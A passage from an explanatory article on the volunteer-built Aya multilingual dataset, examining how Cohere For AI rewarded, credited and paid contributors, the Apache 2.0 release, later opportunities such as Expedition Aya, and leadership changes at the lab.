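Singh and colleagues give the reward levels as 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. Volunteers who reached a level received a certificate and specially designed Aya clothing, with a different package for each level. Cohere For AI's brochure gives the same three numbers in "Contribution Points", which would make the levels much easier to reach. At three points for a full edit, a volunteer could reach 5,000 points with 1,667 edits.

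Points are the more likely measure. The brochure lists 24 people at the top level, about 110 at the middle one and 36 at the lowest. If the levels referred to contributions, these 170 people would have made nearly 250,000 between them, more than the entire dataset contains. (Ratings and discarded edits could account for some of the excess, but probably not for all of it.)

The clothing was difficult to deliver, partly because war had reduced the postal service in some volunteers' countries to a few days a month. According to Singh and colleagues, the organisers had to give up on sending it to Somalia and Yemen, where Canada Post, DHL and FedEx could not ship, and to Palestine, where sending a single T-shirt would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars. The brochure prints a Somali flag beside three of the 24 names at the top level, so some of the volunteers who did the most work probably never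 got their gift.

### Who got their name on what

The brochure credits people under several headings, and many of them appear more than once. Hooker herself is on the 500-point list.

| Form of credit | People named |
|---|---|
| 500 points | 36 |
| 1,000 points | About 110 |
| 5,000 points | 24 |
| "Quality Champions", ranked by Aya Score | Nearly 50 |
| "Dataset Champions", who found and formatted existing datasets | 15 |
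| Language Ambassadors for the first model | 61 |
| Core team | 42 |
| Authors of the dataset paper | 33 |

Most people whose work is in the dataset are not on any of these lists. The data card credits them only as part of a total, "2,007 contributors". That seems reasonable for the many who wrote one or two examples, and some may have preferred to stay anonymous.

Authorship is the most valuable item in the table, at least for people who want a career in research, because universities and employers look at publications. Aya opened authorship to people outside the company. Of the 33 authors, 14 list the lab's open-science community as their affiliation, including the first author, Shivalika Singh. Ten were at Cohere or its lab, and the other nine were at universities, other companies or research institutes.

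The organisers seem not to have published a rule for deciding who became an author, but people apparently qualified by building or running the project, and writing thousands of examples was not enough. Thirty-one of the 33 authors were on the core team. The other two are Sebastian Ruder, a researcher at Cohere, and Surya Guthikonda, the Telugu ambassador, who also passed 5,000 points and supplied several Telugu datasets for the Aya Collection. Only four of the 24 people at the top level are authors. Moses Oyeleye, who earned more points than anyone else, is not one of them, nor is Nathanael Carraz Rakotonirina, the ambassador for Malagasy, the language with the most examples.

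Such a rule can be defended, because authors are supposed to answer for a paper's methods and claims, and someone who has written 2,000 questions in Igbo may know nothing about how the team filtered the data. But there are ways to credit a community without making every member answer for the whole paper. Masakhane's 2020 paper on African languages lists its first author as "∀", the mathematical symbol for "for all", to represent the whole community. Aya could have done something similar for free. It could also have told volunteers at the start what would earn authorship, so that those who wanted it could choose their tasks accordingly.

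### Why people worked for nothing

Singh and colleagues write that contributors were motivated by "ideals of community, identity, and social justice" rather than money. Ambassadors and contributors wanted their languages to have a place in an economy that increasingly depends on digital information.

Singh and colleagues' main example is the Malagasy ambassador, who was planning hackathons for 2024 to build voice-to-text apps with the Aya Dataset. The apps would help Malagasy speakers who cannot read or write to take part in the modern economy. The plan was ambitious because the dataset contains only text, and such an app also needs recordings of speech. Singh and colleagues add that French colonial rule had put Malagasy at risk of extinction. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that it is now the national language of Madagascar and has more than 20 million speakers, but the colonial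 history may help to explain why people felt strongly about the language.

The Telugu group had the more specific aim of filling a gap in chatbots' knowledge with its Sathakam poems. Guthikonda added poems, jokes, recipes and news articles to the Aya Collection.

Contributors also socialised, swapping playlists of songs from their home countries, childhood recipes and photographs of the views from their home offices.

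Most of this evidence comes from the organisers, who had an obvious interest in describing their volunteers as idealists. They offer examples rather than a survey, and people who needed to be paid would mostly not have joined. The organisers also used leaderboards and T-shirts, so they didn't rely on idealism alone. The Sinhala ambassador gives a more down-to-earth account of signing up after seeing a message on Discord. Several partner organisations were colleges and student clubs, and a certificate from an AI company's lab may also have motivated students.

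### The people who were paid

Some people were paid for similar work. Singh and colleagues report that the professionals who corrected the machine-translated test prompts earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour, Cohere's standard rate for highly complex tasks. Some of these annotators were students, and others had jobs and did annotation as a "side gig". Three or four people worked on each language, and a second annotator checked every edit.

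The paid professionals did work similar to that of volunteers who corrected translated examples on the platform. The professionals had stricter instructions, and the team needed a reliable test set by a certain point, which is a reason to hire people rather than wait for volunteers. But the professionals worked in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, all high-resource languages under the paper's classification. Speakers of low-resource languages, for whom the project mainly existed, were not paid for their editing.

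Paying the volunteers 30 Canadian dollars an hour might have cost about 510,000 dollars, if each of the 204,114 examples took five minutes and the work totalled about 17,000 hours. The five minutes is a guess, and the total leaves out ratings, discarded work and the hours ambassadors spent recruiting. The full cost could easily have been twice as high.

This would have been a serious expense for a small research lab, but Cohere, the company behind it, was not poor. Torys' *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025) puts its value at US$6.8 billion in August 2025, eighteen months after Aya's release.

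Paying contributors would also have been difficult in practice. The lab would have had to pay well over a thousand people in about a hundred countries, including some where no courier would deliver. Paying per example would have given people a stronger reason to submit chatbot-written text, which the team had no evident way to detect. These are understandable reasons for not paying everybody, but weaker reasons for not paying the few dozen people who did the most, or the ambassadors, whose role resembled a part-time job.

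### Free labour for an AI company?

The objection is that Cohere's lab obtained 204,000 examples from volunteers in exchange for some T-shirts. Many of the people who wrote them lived in countries far poorer than Canada. The lab set the aims, announced the results and put its name on the model. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and nothing prevents it from training them on the volunteers' work. Even if it never does, it has gained publicity. The project's page on the company's website, Cohere Labs' *Aya*, has a menu that lists the Aya models beside commercial ones such as Command.

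The project's own principles make the objection harder to dismiss. Singh and colleagues complain that AI research undervalues dataset creation and plays down the contributions of the people who do it. They also call Aya participatory research and cite a 2022 paper by Abeba Birhane and others, *Power to the People?*. *Power to the People?* warns that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends, and argues that much depends on who is meant to benefit most.

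Aya's defenders can reply that the lab gave the data away. It released the Aya Dataset under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the data and build commercial products with it. This was more generous than usual. Singh and colleagues compare it with Alpaca and Bactrian-X, whose licences rule out commercial use, and with the data Meta used to tune Llama 2, which is not available. Cohere's competitors, or a start-up in Antananarivo, can use the volunteers' examples on the same terms as Cohere.

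The team also released the code for the Aya Annotation Platform. A community that disliked the lab's decisions could, in principle, set up its own copy and collect data under its own rules, though it would have to pay for hosting and recruit volunteers.

The lab also released the much larger Aya Collection under Apache 2.0, but Singh and colleagues list one of its translated source datasets as non-commercial and the licences of two others as unknown. A cautious company would want to check those parts before using them. The volunteers didn't write that material, and their original examples are not affected.

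The open release is a good answer to the charge that Cohere took the volunteers' work for itself, but a weaker one to the charge that Cohere was better placed to profit from it. An AI company already has the computers and engineers to use a new dataset, and most of the volunteers do not. The Apache 2.0 licence also doesn't require anyone who makes money from the data to share that money with the people who wrote it.

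Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends a good deal on how much someone contributed. A person who spent an evening writing two questions about local food, knowing the results would be free for everyone, has little to complain about. Someone who spent months on thousands of examples and received a certificate, a T-shirt and a line in a brochure has more reason to complain. Such people presumably thought the work was worth doing, since they could have stopped at any time. But authorship or a modest payment would have been a more fitting reward, and the lab could at least have offered authorship.

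### What contributors did next

The other part of the defence is that volunteers gained skills and contacts, and there are some signs that they did. The dataset paper lists its third author, Daniel D'souza, as a member of the community, and the later brochure lists D'souza as a member of Cohere For AI. D'souza and Singh were both on the core team for Aya Expanse. But they had been among the project's leading builders, so their progress is weak evidence of a typical contributor's prospects.

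For everyone else, the lab organised Expedition Aya, a six-week programme in which teams developed their own multilingual research projects. The first apparently ran in the summer of 2024. Anyone could join, even without research experience or previous work on Aya. Cohere For AI offered help with finding teammates, technical guidance, regular check-ins, branded gifts and credits for using its models online. It did not offer computing power for training, any other funding, or support after the closing event. Teams that wanted to train a model had to find their own computing power, so the expedition did little about the shortage that had helped to inspire Aya.

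The terms of the models also changed. On the expedition's website, the lab describes Aya 101 as "open-source" but its successor, Aya 23, as "open weights", meaning people can download the trained model. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse both came with a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A volunteer who wanted to build a business could still use the Aya Dataset and Aya 101, but needed a separate agreement to use the newer and better models.

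The most encouraging evidence comes from Uganda. In *From Reviewing Words to Building Africa's AI* (2026), Kato Steven Mubiru describes how an email from the lab asking for help checking a spreadsheet of Luganda words led to a career. Luganda was not in the original dataset. In 2025 Mubiru and a colleague, Bakunga Bronson, led Afri-Aya, which tests how well models understand images and text from 13 African languages and cultures. The project won the Gold Award at that year's Expedition Aya.

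The two also founded a company, Crane AI Labs. For a later expedition based on Tiny Aya, a family of small models, their team spent two weeks building Tiny Facade, free software that lets Android apps run a multilingual model without an internet connection. According to Mubiru, a model with 3.35 billion parameters outperformed one more than twice its size on Luganda, even though the smaller model had no training in operating other software. The team also found and fixed a bug in a widely used tool for running models. Julia Kreutzer, a researcher at the lab, mentored them.

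Mubiru says that the lab provided "not just access, but apprenticeship", and that most people stay in the community because of the mentorship. One lesson was that crediting every contributor "is not politeness; it is rigor". This is a good lesson, but the authorship of the dataset paper only partly reflects it.

This is one success story from the lab's own community blog, and people who gained nothing from volunteering are unlikely to write for it. Mubiru also seems to have joined after the 2023 volunteers had finished. The account shows that some people did get opportunities, and that these continued after the first release, but not how common they were.

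### The lab after Hooker

Contributors who hoped for mentoring or further projects depended on the lab to keep providing them, and its leadership changed in 2025. The Logic reported that August that Hooker would leave Cohere the following month. Her announcement came days before Cohere announced its 500-million-dollar funding round. BetaKit later reported in *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* that she had moved to Adaption Labs, which aims to train AI with less data and energy.

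Marzieh Fadaee succeeded her, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Fadaee had been a staff research scientist at the lab and is one of the dataset paper's three corresponding authors, so she had worked on Aya before she became head of the lab.

Cohere also hired Joelle Pineau, formerly of Meta, as its first chief AI officer, whose role includes overseeing the lab. The Logic still described the lab as a non-profit arm, and Singh and colleagues had labelled the dataset's publisher "Not-for-profit - Tech". But the formal separation meant to protect the lab's independence looks weaker with a senior Cohere executive overseeing it.

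In late 2026, Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community* was still inviting researchers, engineers, linguists, social scientists and "lifelong learners" to join the community, which it said reached more than 100 countries. Mubiru and Bronson, who lead the community's African group, write that the group has grown beyond what two people can manage. They are mentoring possible successors, with a session on the third Tuesday of every month.
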